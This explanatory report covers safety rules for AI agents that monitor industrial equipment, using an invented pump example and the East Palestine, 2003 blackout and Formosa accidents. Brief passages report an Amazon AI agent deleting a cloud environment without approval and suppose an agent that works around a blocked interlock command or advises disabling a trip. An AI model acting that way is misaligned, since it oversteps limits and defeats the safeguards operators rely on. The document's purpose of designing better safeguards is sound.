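# Safety rules for industrial AI agents in monitoring and maintenance

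## Industrial monitoring agents and the parts of a safety rule

An industrial agent is AI software that monitors equipment and can act on its own, such as by alerting someone, opening a work order or requesting a change to a machine. Newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chat assistants, and connect to plant data and maintenance software. Industrial agents work in or next to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A mistake there can ruin a bearing, stop a production line or hurt someone.

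Plants therefore need rules for their agents. Some rules require actions, such as monitoring a reading, alerting someone when it rises, and keeping a record. Others prohibit actions, such as altering protections or changing anything without authority. Either kind can look complete and still fail in routine operation because its author forgot a deadline, didn't name who should receive the alert, or assumed the machine would be running when it was stopped. A rule set is incomplete when it doesn't cover a foreseeable situation, or handles one wrongly because it lacks a condition, exception, deadline or recipient.

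### What the agents do

Maintenance agents start from data that plants already collect. *Industrial Agentic AI*, a survey by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that examines sensor measurements, alarm logs, inspection results and maintenance records to find the likely cause of anything abnormal. The agent also estimates a part's remaining useful life, which is how long it should last under stated operating assumptions. It then recommends an inspection or a repair based on these findings, how critical the machine is, and production needs. After the repair, it compares the machine's behaviour with its earlier condition and records the outcome.

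Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, describe an agent from IBM that manages work orders for chillers, the machines that produce cold water for cooling. They developed it on real data from 11 chillers. An engineer types a request that names the asset, the task and the time frame. The language model then writes a short program that calls ready-made analysis functions, runs it, reads the result and repeats until it has an answer. One function forecasts work orders from past ones. Another takes the alerts that sensors have triggered, maps them to kinds of failure and ranks them by frequency and severity. A similar function works from anomalies in performance figures. The agent then suggests a work order and gives its reasons. Zhou and Patel describe the framework as general enough for pumps and generators too, though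 their case study covers only chillers.

A commercial product from Rotomate, a Finnish start-up, works in much the same way. Its chief executive, Mikko Kuusisto, explained the design in *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. Conventional signal processing analyses the vibration and gives the same result for the same data. Language-model agents then write the diagnosis, the reasons and the maintenance assignment, and a human confirms every final decision. Later versions are planned to order spare parts and create work orders in the customer's own system, but Kuusisto does not count AI that starts physical maintenance by itself among the company's short-term aims. This is the company's own account, but a vendor has little reason to understate what its software can do.

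Other vendors have announced agents that would go further. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while plant personnel stay in control of critical decisions. An agent that recommends a lower pump speed needs rules about whom to tell and how soon, and if it can also initiate the change, it needs rules about when it may do so.

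### How much autonomy plants grant

As far as anyone has measured, AI agents do not yet have much authority in industrial operations. The largest numbers come from Cisco (2026), a network equipment maker, which surveyed more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries. Computer Weekly's *Cisco*, a news report on the survey, says that 61% of organisations use AI in live industrial operations, with 20% reporting mature use at scale. These figures measure use and show almost nothing about authority, because a camera that rejects scratched panels counts the same as an agent that slows a motor. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), a survey by an accounting and advisory firm, found that 48% of manufacturers are still only piloting AI and 7% have a tested plan for responding to an AI incident.

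There is less evidence that bears directly on authority. Advania, an IT services company, mapped the Finnish market for OT networks, and the head of its network business, Timo Lindfors, told ETN that he knew of no OT site in the country where AI changes the network without human approval. His customers want the AI to explain what it proposes to do, why, and at what risk before they make the change themselves or let the AI make it. At many critical sites, even a human expert cannot make a change without a second expert checking it. Lindfors wants the same control for AI, along with a plan for undoing the change. He expects sites to loosen these limits as they see what works. His account covers the networks that connect the machines, not the machines themselves, but plants are probably at least as cautious about letting AI change the machines.

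Many manufacturing leaders expect agents to go well beyond this. Smart Industry's *Study* (2025) reports that 74% of the 216 senior manufacturing leaders in a poll expected agents to handle between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions without human approval by 2028. These answers are forecasts, and the poll was run by Amazon's cloud division and a consultancy, which both sell such systems.

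Ren and colleagues sort industrial agents into five levels of capability, with humans involved at every level. Level 1 agents retrieve documents and run calculations on instruction. Level 2 agents complete well-defined tasks, such as routine fault diagnosis, and need human help when something falls outside the task's boundaries. Level 3 agents handle whole scenarios, including maintenance decisions, generally with human confirmation for safety-critical operations. Level 4 agents coordinate several processes, with human supervision for major failures and high-risk operations. Level 5 agents improve their own skills, still subject to validation and human governance. The survey describes current industrial use as "at an early stage" and often dependent on predefined workflows. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment*, written from the buyer's perspective, similarly says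 that agents coordinate far more than they control, helping to decide what needs attention, which technician should go and which part the job requires.

An agent that cannot act on the machine does harm mainly by failing to report something or by reporting something false. Its duties therefore already matter a great deal, while its bans matter less now than they will later.

### The layers around the agent

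An agent is added to a plant that already has several layers of equipment and records, each with a different function. The example used here to distinguish them is P-101, a pump that sends cooling water to a chemical reactor and has a standby pump beside it. The pump, its agent and all their numbers are invented.

A sensor on the bearing housing measures P-101's vibration, which is normally about 3 millimetres per second (mm/s). The reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that directly runs a machine. The PLC starts and stops the motor, and it contains interlocks, which are automatic rules that block an action while a dangerous condition holds. One interlock prevents P-101 from starting while its inlet valve is shut. The PLC also has a trip, which automatically stops the motor if vibration reaches 11 mm/s.

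The control room is the layer above the PLC, where people watch the process through a supervisory system known as SCADA. If cooling water flow drops below 80% of normal, an alarm sounds and an operator has to act, most likely by starting the standby pump. If the operator does not or cannot act, the safety instrumented system provides further protection. This equipment brings a process to a safe state when limits are passed, and at this plant it closes the reactor's feed valves once cooling flow drops below 60%. It is separate from the PLC so that a fault there does not disable the safety system as well.

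The last layer is memory. A historian, a database of readings over time, stores the vibration curve, and the maintenance record holds inspections, repairs and open work orders. Maintenance records vary in quality. The chiller work orders that Zhou and Patel used were manually written free text, unlabeled and full of jargon, so they had to create a list of 137 failure and maintenance codes before the agent could make much use of the work orders.

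P-101's agent reads the sensor and the historian, writes to the maintenance record and sends alerts to people. It can also submit requests to change the pump's operation. In the architecture that Ren and colleagues set out, a verification step compares each such request with operating limits and the state of the equipment. The request then waits for recorded human approval if the rules require it. Even then, it remains subject to the control logic and interlocks. For example, if the agent requests a pump start while the inlet valve is shut, the pump stays off.

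The layers below the agent work without it. The PLC will stop the pump at 11 mm/s whether or not an agent is running, so an agent failure does not make the reactor explode. But no other layer at this plant responds to vibration between 3 and 11 mm/s, so the plant depends on the agent alone for the early warning that lets it repair a bearing before losing the pump. Another danger is a bypass, which is the deliberate disabling of an interlock, alarm or safety function, with or without authorisation. An agent with access to settings could in principle cause one, for instance by raising the trip from 11 to 15 mm/s.

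### Duties, bans and defaults

Suppose the plant gives P-101's agent four rules:

1. The agent must monitor the vibration of P-101.
2. The agent must send an alert when vibration exceeds 7 mm/s.
3. The agent must log its decisions.
4. The agent must never override a protection.

The first three rules are obligations, or things the agent must do. A good obligation also specifies the deadline, whom the action is for and what proof is required. The fourth rule is a prohibition, or something the agent must not do. A permission covers something the agent may do but does not have to. The four rules contain no permissions, so it is unclear whether the agent may start the standby pump.

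Whether the agent may start the standby pump depends on the default, which applies when no rule covers a case. If the default is to allow, the agent may start the pump and do anything else that rule 4 does not cover. If the default is to deny, it may not. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) choose denial in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, which seems sensible for machinery. But a default of denial only settles what happens when the agent attempts something its rules do not mention. It does not require the agent to act, so an agent that sits idle all night complies with it fully.

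An exception is a stated circumstance in which a rule does not apply or gives way to another. Joshi and colleagues, whose policy language comes from work on access to data and computer systems, distinguish two ways to create one. A dispensation releases the agent from a duty in specified circumstances. A priority rule ranks one rule above another, so that a company can ban the export of regulated data and still let an agent export it with a credential from the right compliance authority. Without the ranking, both the ban and the permission would apply to the same request, and someone would have to guess which takes precedence.

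The discharge of a duty is the act that fulfils it. If the duty is to inform the shift engineer, neither a log line reading "alert sent" nor an email in a full inbox discharges it. A fallback duty, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation, is what must be done once another duty has been breached. Some rule writers leave it out, probably because they picture their rules being followed.

### The parts of a rule

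Joshi and colleagues give two everyday duties as examples. One gives compliance officers 60 seconds to record that they have read a regulated dataset. The other requires any system that installs new software on a production machine to tell the company's head of information security (CISO). Both duties are clear enough to follow, but each is missing something different.

| Part | The question it answers | Logging data access | Reporting an installation |
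|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act? | The compliance officer | The system |
| Trigger | What starts the duty? | Reading a dataset | Installing software |
| Condition | In which circumstances? | The dataset is regulated | The machine is in production |
| Act | What must the actor do? | Log the access | Notify |
| Deadline | By when? | Within 60 seconds | Open |
| Recipient | To whom? | Open | The CISO |
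| Exception | When does the rule give way? | Open | Open |
| Proof of discharge | How can others tell that it happened? | The log entry, if someone looks | Open |

Not every rule needs all eight parts. A log entry may have no recipient, and some rules should have no exceptions. But software that follows the rule can't tell from the text whether the author left a part blank on purpose or overlooked it. An experienced technician fills such blanks from habit, for example by calling the control room instead of emailing. A language model may also fill them, but differently from one run to the next.

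Trigger and condition are easy to confuse. The trigger is an event, such as vibration crossing 7 mm/s. The condition is the situation when that event occurs. For machinery, this is mostly the machine state, meaning the current values that describe the equipment, such as its speed, its level, or whether a guard is closed. The Swedish research institute RISE illustrates why the condition matters with a temperature of 50 degrees, which can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system.

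### Why a missed duty can leave only silence

In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, a ban is a duty not to do something. If O(a) means "a must happen" and F(a) means "a must not happen", then F(a) is the same as O(not a), and a is permitted exactly when O(not a) does not hold. Duties and bans behave very differently in a plant, even though the logic defines one in terms of the other.

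An agent has to send a command to break a ban, and a safeguard between the agent and the machine can refuse that command. Interlocks have always worked this way. For AI agents, developers have begun to add policy engines, programs outside the language model that check each proposed action against the rules before it runs. Joshi and colleagues note that a joint advisory from American and allied cybersecurity agencies also recommends a check at every call rather than a single check at start-up. These checks cover only commands, so an agent that cannot disable the vibration trip might still advise a technician to disable it.

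A missed duty produces no command that could be refused. Detecting it requires a clock, because someone has to notice that an event did not occur in time. Joshi and colleagues' design includes a clock, registers each duty with a deadline, and escalates if the duty has not been discharged by then. If rule 2 sets no time limit, P-101's agent never definitely breaks it, because the agent could still send the alert later.

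In Joshi and colleagues' examples, the duty follows from the agent's own action, such as installing software, which the policy engine detects. A duty to alert, however, is triggered by an event in the machine, so if the agent is the only thing monitoring the machine and misses that event, the deadline for alerting does not start.

Researchers at RISE built a simulated sawmill in which AI agents supervised the timber kiln, diagnosed faults and requested measures within preset limits. A moisture sensor then gradually began to give false values. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that none of the AI models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged and no alarm went off. The article, a short piece in a Swedish trade paper, does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the trial is evidence that agents can fail this way, but not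 of how often they do. The preset limits did not help because they only restricted what the agents could request, and the agents failed to make a request that was needed. RISE is now working on adding context to industrial data: what a sensor measures, where it is, which unit it uses, and which values are plausible for the process.

### What the pump's four rules leave open

The agent could obey all four of its rules and still not prevent a reactor shutdown. Suppose vibration at P-101 passes 7 mm/s at 02:10. The agent logs it and alerts the maintenance planner, who is asleep and won't read the alert until 07:30. At 05:40 vibration reaches 11 mm/s and the PLC stops the pump. The flow alarm sounds, and the operator tries to start the standby pump, but it has been disassembled for a seal change. Cooling flow drops below 60%, and the safety instrumented system shuts down the reactor. Nobody is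 hurt, but the plant loses a day of production.

Some of what went wrong that night, and a good deal that could go wrong on other nights, comes down to seven kinds of gap:

1. A missing condition. For half a minute after every start P-101 shakes at 8 mm/s before it settles. Rule 2 requires an alert each time, and operators soon learn to ignore them. The same limit holds when the standby pump is out of service, although a reading of 6 would then be worth a phone call.
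2. A missing exception. To replace the vibration sensor, a technician with a signed permit needs the trip off for an hour. That is an authorised bypass, and "never" in rule 4 rules out the agent's help with it. People will then find a way around the agent, and they may keep using it afterwards.
3. A missing deadline. Rule 2 allows an alert after ten seconds or after ten hours. Rule 1 has the same trouble, since one reading a week is also monitoring.
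4. A missing recipient. The planner got the alert, while the control-room operator, the only person awake who could have done something about it, did not.
5. A missing priority between rules. Suppose the log server is down at 02:10. An alert is a decision, so an alert without a log entry breaks rule 3, and holding the alert back breaks rule 2. A human would send it without a second thought. Software that has to write its log before it acts would wait.
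6. A missing fallback duty. The planner does not answer. Perhaps the agent should try someone else, or ask for the load on P-101 to come down, but once the first alert has gone out the rules require nothing more of it. Nor do they require anything particular of an agent that notices at 04:00 that it should have sent the alert at 02:10.
7. A missing duty to report the agent's own failure. If the sensor signal freezes at 3.1 mm/s, the agent can read 3.1 every ten seconds until morning and comply with rule 1 throughout. If the agent itself crashes, the operators receive no alerts, which is also what they receive when the pump is healthy.

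## The East Palestine derailment and the 2003 blackout as failures of alerting rules

Several of the gaps in the pump's four rules have already contributed to accidents that involved no AI agent. In February 2023, a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after trackside sensors measured one of its wheel bearings getting hotter over 30 miles. In August 2003, an Ohio electricity company's alarm software failed without its operators knowing, and by the evening some 50 million people had no power. The railway and the electricity company both relied on conventional software that compared measurements with limits and alerted people, which is also much of what a monitoring agent does. The railway's sensors worked, but its rules let a dangerous trend pass. The electricity company had alarms for failing lines but no alarm to alert operators if the alarm software itself failed.

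### A bearing that heated up between detectors

A wheel bearing lets a railway axle turn with little friction. A failing bearing heats up, and if the train keeps going, the heat can destroy the axle. Railways therefore place hot bearing detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of each bearing as the train passes. The readings are in degrees above the outside air temperature, so that hot weather is not mistaken for a failing bearing.

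The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the failed bearing's readings in its preliminary report of February 2023:

| Detector | Distance before East Palestine detector | Bearing, above air temperature | Action required of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 30 miles | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 19 miles | 103°F | None |
| East Palestine | 0 miles | 253°F | Stop, then remove the car |

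The railway, Norfolk Southern, used fixed limits. If a bearing was 170°F to 200°F above air temperature, the crew had to stop and inspect it. Above 200°F, they had to take the car out of the train. They also had to stop if the two bearings on one axle differed by 115°F or more. That rule could not have worked at Salem, where one bearing was 103°F above air temperature, because the other would have had to be colder than the air.

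So the crew received no alert until the train reached the last detector. By then, according to the NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*, the bearing was about to make its axle fail. The crew began to slow the train, but 38 cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials.

### What a rule on the rise might have caught

Between Sebring and Salem, the bearing's reading rose by 65°F in about 11 miles, or 6°F per mile. It was possible to predict at Salem that, at that rate, the bearing would pass the 170°F limit after another 11 miles and the 200°F limit after 16, before it reached the next detector 19 miles away.

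If the railway had used a trend rule that required a stop whenever a bearing's temperature rose by 50°F or more between two detectors, the train would have stopped near Salem. At 47 mph, its speed when it derailed, that is about 25 minutes before it reached the East Palestine detector.

A threshold of 50°F is easy to choose after the accident. Bearings also warm up for harmless reasons, such as a dragging brake that later releases, and some detectors read a little high. The East Palestine train had 149 cars, and a freight car normally has eight bearings, so each detector took nearly 1,200 readings. If a trend rule were wrong about one bearing in 10,000, it would stop a train of this length without cause at about one detector in nine. Over three detectors, the chance of at least one needless stop would be about 30%. A railway could reduce this by requiring a second sign, for instance that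 the bearing is also much hotter than the others on the same side of the train. It would have to test any such rule on the readings of thousands of ordinary trains, because three readings from one bad bearing can't show how often the rule would stop trains needlessly.

The NTSB statement attributes the late warning partly to the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, and also to the railway's operating procedures and the spacing between detectors. A trackside detector measures heat on the outside, so the 103°F reading at Salem probably understated the danger. This error directly affects a fixed limit, because a reading that is too low stays under the limit. A trend rule is less affected if the error is about the same at each detector, because the error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next. If one detector reads low and the next does not, the trend is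 wrong too.

Detector spacing matters under either kind of rule. A detector 15 miles after Salem would have measured the bearing at roughly 190 to 220°F, depending on whether one extends the earlier rise or draws a straight line to the final reading. Even the fixed limits would then have stopped the train, about four miles before the detector that did sound the alarm. In the terms used for the pump, "monitor the bearing" lacked a deadline. On a railway the interval between readings is a distance, and the longest safe interval depends on how fast a bearing can go from acceptable to failing.

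A trend alert also needs someone free to act on it. Norfolk Southern sent detector data to a central desk, whose analysts could contact a crew. A trend rule belongs at such a desk because a single detector has only its own reading. But Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment* reports that the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, pointed to the railway's procedures and inadequate staffing for communicating detector information. A trend alert sent to an analyst busy with other trains would be little better than the pump agent's alert to a sleeping planner. The rule has to name someone who can stop the train, or set a time limit after which the alert goes to the crew even if the desk hasn't responded.

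Norfolk Southern responded in March 2023 with a six-point safety plan. It reported an average of 13.9 miles between detectors on its main network and promised to add about 200 detectors and review stretches where the gap exceeded 15 miles. The average is of little use here, because the bearing failed on a stretch where the gap was 19 miles. The railway also promised to work with the rest of the industry on alert temperatures and on finding patterns in detector data. Finding patterns looks the most useful of these measures. The large US railways agreed that spring to stop trains when a bearing was 170°F hotter than the surrounding air, but this limit would have made no difference at Salem.

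### An alarm system that stopped without an alarm

The blackout of 14 August 2003 spread over parts of eight American states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the fullest account, traces the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

FirstEnergy's operators monitored their part of the grid through an energy management system, which collects measurements from power lines and substations and sounds an alarm when a device changes state unexpectedly or a value passes a limit. Operators depend on these alarms because no one can follow thousands of values at once. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new events piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly correct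 data and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could still have found a line's true condition by looking it up on the right screen, but without an alarm they had no reason to look.

| Time | Event | Who at FirstEnergy knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls | Nobody |
| 14:41 | Main server fails; backup takes over | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | IT staff, by automatic page |
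| 15:05 | First major line touches a tree and switches off | Nobody in the control room |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | IT staff, who believe they have repaired it |
| 15:32 | Second major line switches off | Nobody in the control room |
| 15:41 | Third major line switches off | Nobody in the control room |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating | IT staff and that operator |

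FirstEnergy did have a working rule for server failures, and its computers paged the IT staff each time. But the IT staff did not notify the control room, and the company had no effective procedure for the two groups to communicate. As with the pump, the alert reached people who could not do what the situation required, because the IT staff could restart a server but only the operators could reduce the load on the grid.

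The restart at 15:08 was worse in a way, because it appeared to have worked. Diagnostic checks showed the server and all its programs running, but the alarm program, though running, was still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms had come back, and FirstEnergy had no effective procedure for testing its monitoring tools after a repair.

### How operators read the silence

The operators did receive warnings from outside. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, phoned about a line between the two companies that had switched off and come back on five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm and no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the event, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that without any alarms he saw no problem. A minute later AEP, also misled by the missing alarms, dismissed the evidence from its own equipment as a "fluke".

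Many of the paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room also became misleading once both servers had failed. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed. A flat line suggests a stable grid, just as a vibration sensor frozen at its last reading suggests a healthy pump.

When someone phones to report an event that should have set off an alarm but didn't, either the caller is mistaken or the alarm system has failed. The operators considered only the first possibility. This is understandable because their alarms were usually right, although FirstEnergy's staff later told investigators that the alarm program had failed before. A written rule could have helped by requiring operators to test the alarms before dismissing such a report. If they had followed it after AEP's first call, they would have had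 about half an hour before the first major line failed.

Because the alarm program was silent, FirstEnergy's operators also missed a fixed deadline. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating policies, required a utility to bring its system back to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing an important line. FirstEnergy lost such a line at 15:05, so it had until 15:35. Its operators began to understand what had happened at around 15:45, so they had broken the rule before they knew it applied. The rule specified who had to act, what event required it, what they had to do and by when, but the operators could learn of the event only through the alarm program or a phone call they were inclined to disbelieve.

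Earlier knowledge could have made a real difference, although alarms could not have removed the overgrown trees that caused each of the three lines to fail. The first line failed while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05 the overloaded line between the Sammis and Star substations switched off, and the failure spread through the region within minutes. The task force's modelling indicated that cutting off 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the loss of Sammis-Star, though it might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree. By comparison, the blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts.

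An alarm would have given the operators the chance to cut off those customers, but it is less certain that they would have done so. The task force also found that they lacked adequate emergency training and that FirstEnergy had not shown it had an effective programme for cutting demand by hand.

### The duty to report a loss of monitoring

An alarm rule requires an alarm to sound when a limit is passed. Operators take silence to mean that no limit has been passed, but that inference is valid only while the alarm system works. If the system fails, no alarm sounds whether the grid is healthy or collapsing. A set of alerting rules is therefore incomplete unless it also requires that anyone relying on the alarms be told when they stop working.

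Software failures of this kind are foreseeable, even when the particular bug is not. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the fault at FirstEnergy to software compiled from four million lines of code. No plant can promise that a program of that size will never stall, but it can decide in advance what happens when the program does. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), investigators looked for causes in the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations responsible, and declined to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This is a little severe, because the processor did fail, but it directs attention to what needed fixing. FirstEnergy could have set up its alarm system to raise an alarm about its own failure, and had not.

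NERC's own policies had the same gap. They had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing the control software that operators depended on. They required a plan for losing the main control centre but did not specify what it had to cover. A company could therefore comply with much of the text and still have nobody responsible for noticing that the alarms had stopped working.

The afternoon's events also indicate that a useful duty to report cannot depend only on the failed monitor, because a frozen program may be unable to report that it is frozen. A separate program has to check it. A second computer running the same program is not enough. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else and failed 13 minutes later.

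The check must cover the function people depend on. A check that only confirmed the program was running would have passed at 15:08, when the alarms were not working. A better test sends a harmless artificial event through the whole chain at regular intervals and checks that the resulting alarm appears on the operators' screens. The same applies to an AI agent, because its process can keep running and its status light can stay green after it has stopped evaluating new readings.

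A warning that the alarms have failed must go to the operators who take the absence of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong. IT staff also need to know, but paging them is not a substitute for telling the operators. The operators must also have a fallback, since they still have to run the grid without alarms. FirstEnergy's operators could have gone through their screens by hand, asked neighbouring utilities to report anything unusual and sent people to substations. The task force notes that scanning by hand is slow and that the relevant screen is hard to find among so many, but this is still far better than relying on a failed alarm system. The fallback should end only when a test alarm has reached the control room, because that proves the monitoring is working again.

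The rule might read as follows, with invented times: "A program independent of the alarm system must send a test event every minute. If no alarm appears on the operators' screens within 30 seconds, the program must alert the shift supervisor through a separate channel. Until a test succeeds, an operator must check the main lines by hand every five minutes." The checking program can fail too, but if it continuously displays a signal that it is running, the operators can notice when the signal disappears. A loss of monitoring would then go unnoticed only if both programs failed and nobody noticed that the signal was missing.

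At FirstEnergy, such a rule would have alerted the operators around 14:16, almost 50 minutes before the first major line failed. Even telling IT staff to call the control room after every server page would have given the operators 24 minutes' warning.

### Why alerting on everything is no repair

Although people got too few alerts in both accidents, the blackout also shows the risk of simply sending more. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the grid across FirstEnergy's region, still had working alarms that afternoon. It received signals that FirstEnergy's equipment had switched off, but its staff missed them. To interpret a signal, an operator had to look up which line the flagged switch belonged to, and sometimes do a second lookup to find out which part of the monitored network was affected. Around 15:00, another MISO tool, which calculates what would happen if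 a given line failed, showed several hundred violations at once, some of them concerning FirstEnergy. Few people could have used the information in this form in time.

Process engineers call this an alarm flood. ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation, gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator as a typical sign of a flood. It treats about one alarm in 10 minutes as likely to be acceptable over the long run, and about two as the most an operator can manage. IEC 62682, the international standard developed from it, takes the same approach. These figures are rules of thumb. An operator can silence alarms faster than this, but understanding and acting on each one takes longer.

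In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to the British Health and Safety Executive, which investigated. That is 25 a minute, and even divided evenly between the two operators, it is more than ten times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. The alarms were too numerous and poorly prioritised, so the important ones were mixed in with many that did not matter.

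Alarm floods tend to come at the worst time because a single fault disturbs much of the equipment around it. If a cooling pump stops, flow falls, temperatures rise and pressures change, and each value may pass its own limit. An agent that follows the rule "alert whenever a value is abnormal" would send a separate message about each one. Every message would be true, but there could be so many that operators miss the stopped pump.

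ISA-18.2 defines an alarm narrowly, as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, the event belongs in a log. Under the standard, plant staff write down an alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available before they add it. This process, called rationalisation, produces most of the parts that the pump's second rule lacked. It would also have been useful for the Salem reading. Ignoring a bearing that gains 65°F in 11 miles could cause a derailment, the correct response is to stop the train, and the time available is less than the time it takes to reach the next detector.

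The standard also allows a plant to suppress alarms that are meaningless in the machine's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped. This removes many useless messages, but the plant has to keep a visible list of suppressed alarms and restore them when the state changes. Otherwise, operators will again take a disabled alarm's silence as a sign that the machine is healthy.

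More alerts alone would not have been a good solution in either case. Norfolk Southern could have stopped the train at Salem by lowering its limit to 100°F, but it would also have had to stop every other train with a moderately warm bearing, or send still more messages to a desk that already had too few people. At FirstEnergy, lower limits would not have helped after 14:14, when the alarm system stopped working.

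## The Formosa explosion and an Amazon cloud outage as failures of limits on action

The pump agent's fourth rule, never to override a protection, deals with failures in which someone takes an action that the rules were meant to stop. At East Palestine and in Ohio, the failure was that people did not get a warning they needed. In April 2004, a worker at a plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, bypassed an interlock without permission, and the explosion that followed killed five people. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, an AI agent at Amazon deleted and rebuilt the environment that a cloud service ran in, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Both organisations normally expected a second person to approve such an action, but nothing stopped the worker or the agent from acting without that approval.

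### A valve that would not open

Formosa Plastics' Illiopolis plant made PVC by heating vinyl chloride under pressure in large reactors. Vinyl chloride is highly flammable and turns to gas when it escapes, so nobody should drain a reactor while a batch is in progress. Two operators shared the work on the reactors. One stayed on the upper floor, where the controls and pressure readings were. The other, known as the blaster operator, moved between floors and washed out empty reactors.

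On the evening of 23 April the blaster operator was cleaning reactor D306. He next had to open its drain valve on the lower floor to let the washing water out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably went to D310 by mistake. D310 stood in the same position within another group of four reactors, and it held a full batch. The operator died, so this account is based on interviews with survivors and on where investigators found the valves and hoses.

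He tried to open D310's bottom valve with its switch, but an interlock kept the valve shut whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi), and D310 was at about 70. If he thought he was at D306, which contained only water, a faulty valve would have seemed the most likely explanation. He replaced the air hoses that normally moved the valve with an emergency air hose. The bottom valve opened, and because the drain valve was also open, the reactor emptied into the building.

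About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. The operators upstairs saw the pressure falling, but nobody had told them about the bypass, so they probably assumed something had broken. They stayed to vent the reactor instead of evacuating, and the gas exploded within about five minutes. Four workers died in the explosions and a fifth died in hospital two weeks later. Three others were seriously injured.

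The operator had some signs that he was in the wrong place. Both reactors had number labels, and lamps on the control panels showed the valve positions. D306's bottom valve was already open, so finding it closed should have seemed odd. But the lower floor had no display of a reactor's pressure or status, and operators there did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to ask why the valve would not move.

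An agent can end up in much the same position. When an interlock blocks its command, the agent may receive only a message that the command failed, and a language model trying to finish a task may look for another way to do it. Under a better rule, the agent would treat a blocked command as a sign that it might be wrong about the machine's state. It would have to read the current state again and report the block before trying anything else. Similarly, the first question in *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), a checklist from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, is whether the person can confirm why the device is there.

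### Why the plant had a way around its interlock

The emergency air hose was part of the plant's design. PVC production releases heat, and if cooling fails, the pressure can rise until a relief device vents vinyl chloride into the air, which the plant would have had to report to the environmental authorities. Borden Chemical, which owned the plant until 2002, therefore wrote an emergency procedure for connecting an overheating reactor to an empty one through their bottom valves, to give the contents more room. The interlock prevented this because it kept the bottom valve shut above 10 psi, and the pressure in an overheating reactor is well above that. Borden added the hose so that operators could open the valve anyway.

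The exception was meant for one emergency, but the hose could open the valve at any time, whether the contents would flow into an empty reactor or onto the floor. In principle, Borden could have designed the equipment to allow only the transfer to an empty reactor, for example with a bypass that worked only while the drain valve was locked shut. That would probably have prevented the explosion while still allowing the emergency transfer, though an operator could still have transferred the wrong batch.

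The procedure required a supervisor to authorise the bypass, but the authorisation could be verbal and the supervisor did not have to be present. Nothing enforced this requirement. Anyone could reach the hose, which had no lock, and the control room received no signal when someone used it. The shift supervisor, who survived, said that the blaster operator had not asked for authorisation.

Asking might not have helped. The operator would presumably have reported that the valve on D306 was stuck. A supervisor who knew that D306 was empty could reasonably have agreed to a bypass there, and the operator would then have used it on D310. An approval only protects against this kind of mistake if it applies to a specific machine and someone checks that the worker is at that machine.

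The supervisor had also become harder to reach. Under Borden, each area had a group leader who knew when a bypass was acceptable and could usually get the shift supervisor's permission. Formosa eliminated this post when it bought the plant, which left one shift supervisor responsible for the whole site. Operators still needed authorisation, but getting it now took longer, and the Board thought this made them more likely to act alone.

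### The repairs that came too late

Both owners had been warned. In 1992, Borden's hazard analysis recommended having a supervisor witness every interlock bypass in person and replacing the air hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. A 1999 review recognised that emptying a running reactor could cause a fire and injuries, but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient protection.

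In June 2003, a worker at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which did not ignite. Managers at Illiopolis took no action because Baton Rouge had no interlock on that valve and they considered the two operations too different. In February 2004, an Illiopolis operator used the emergency hose without permission and mistakenly transferred the contents of a running reactor. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion occurred 22 days after the deadline.

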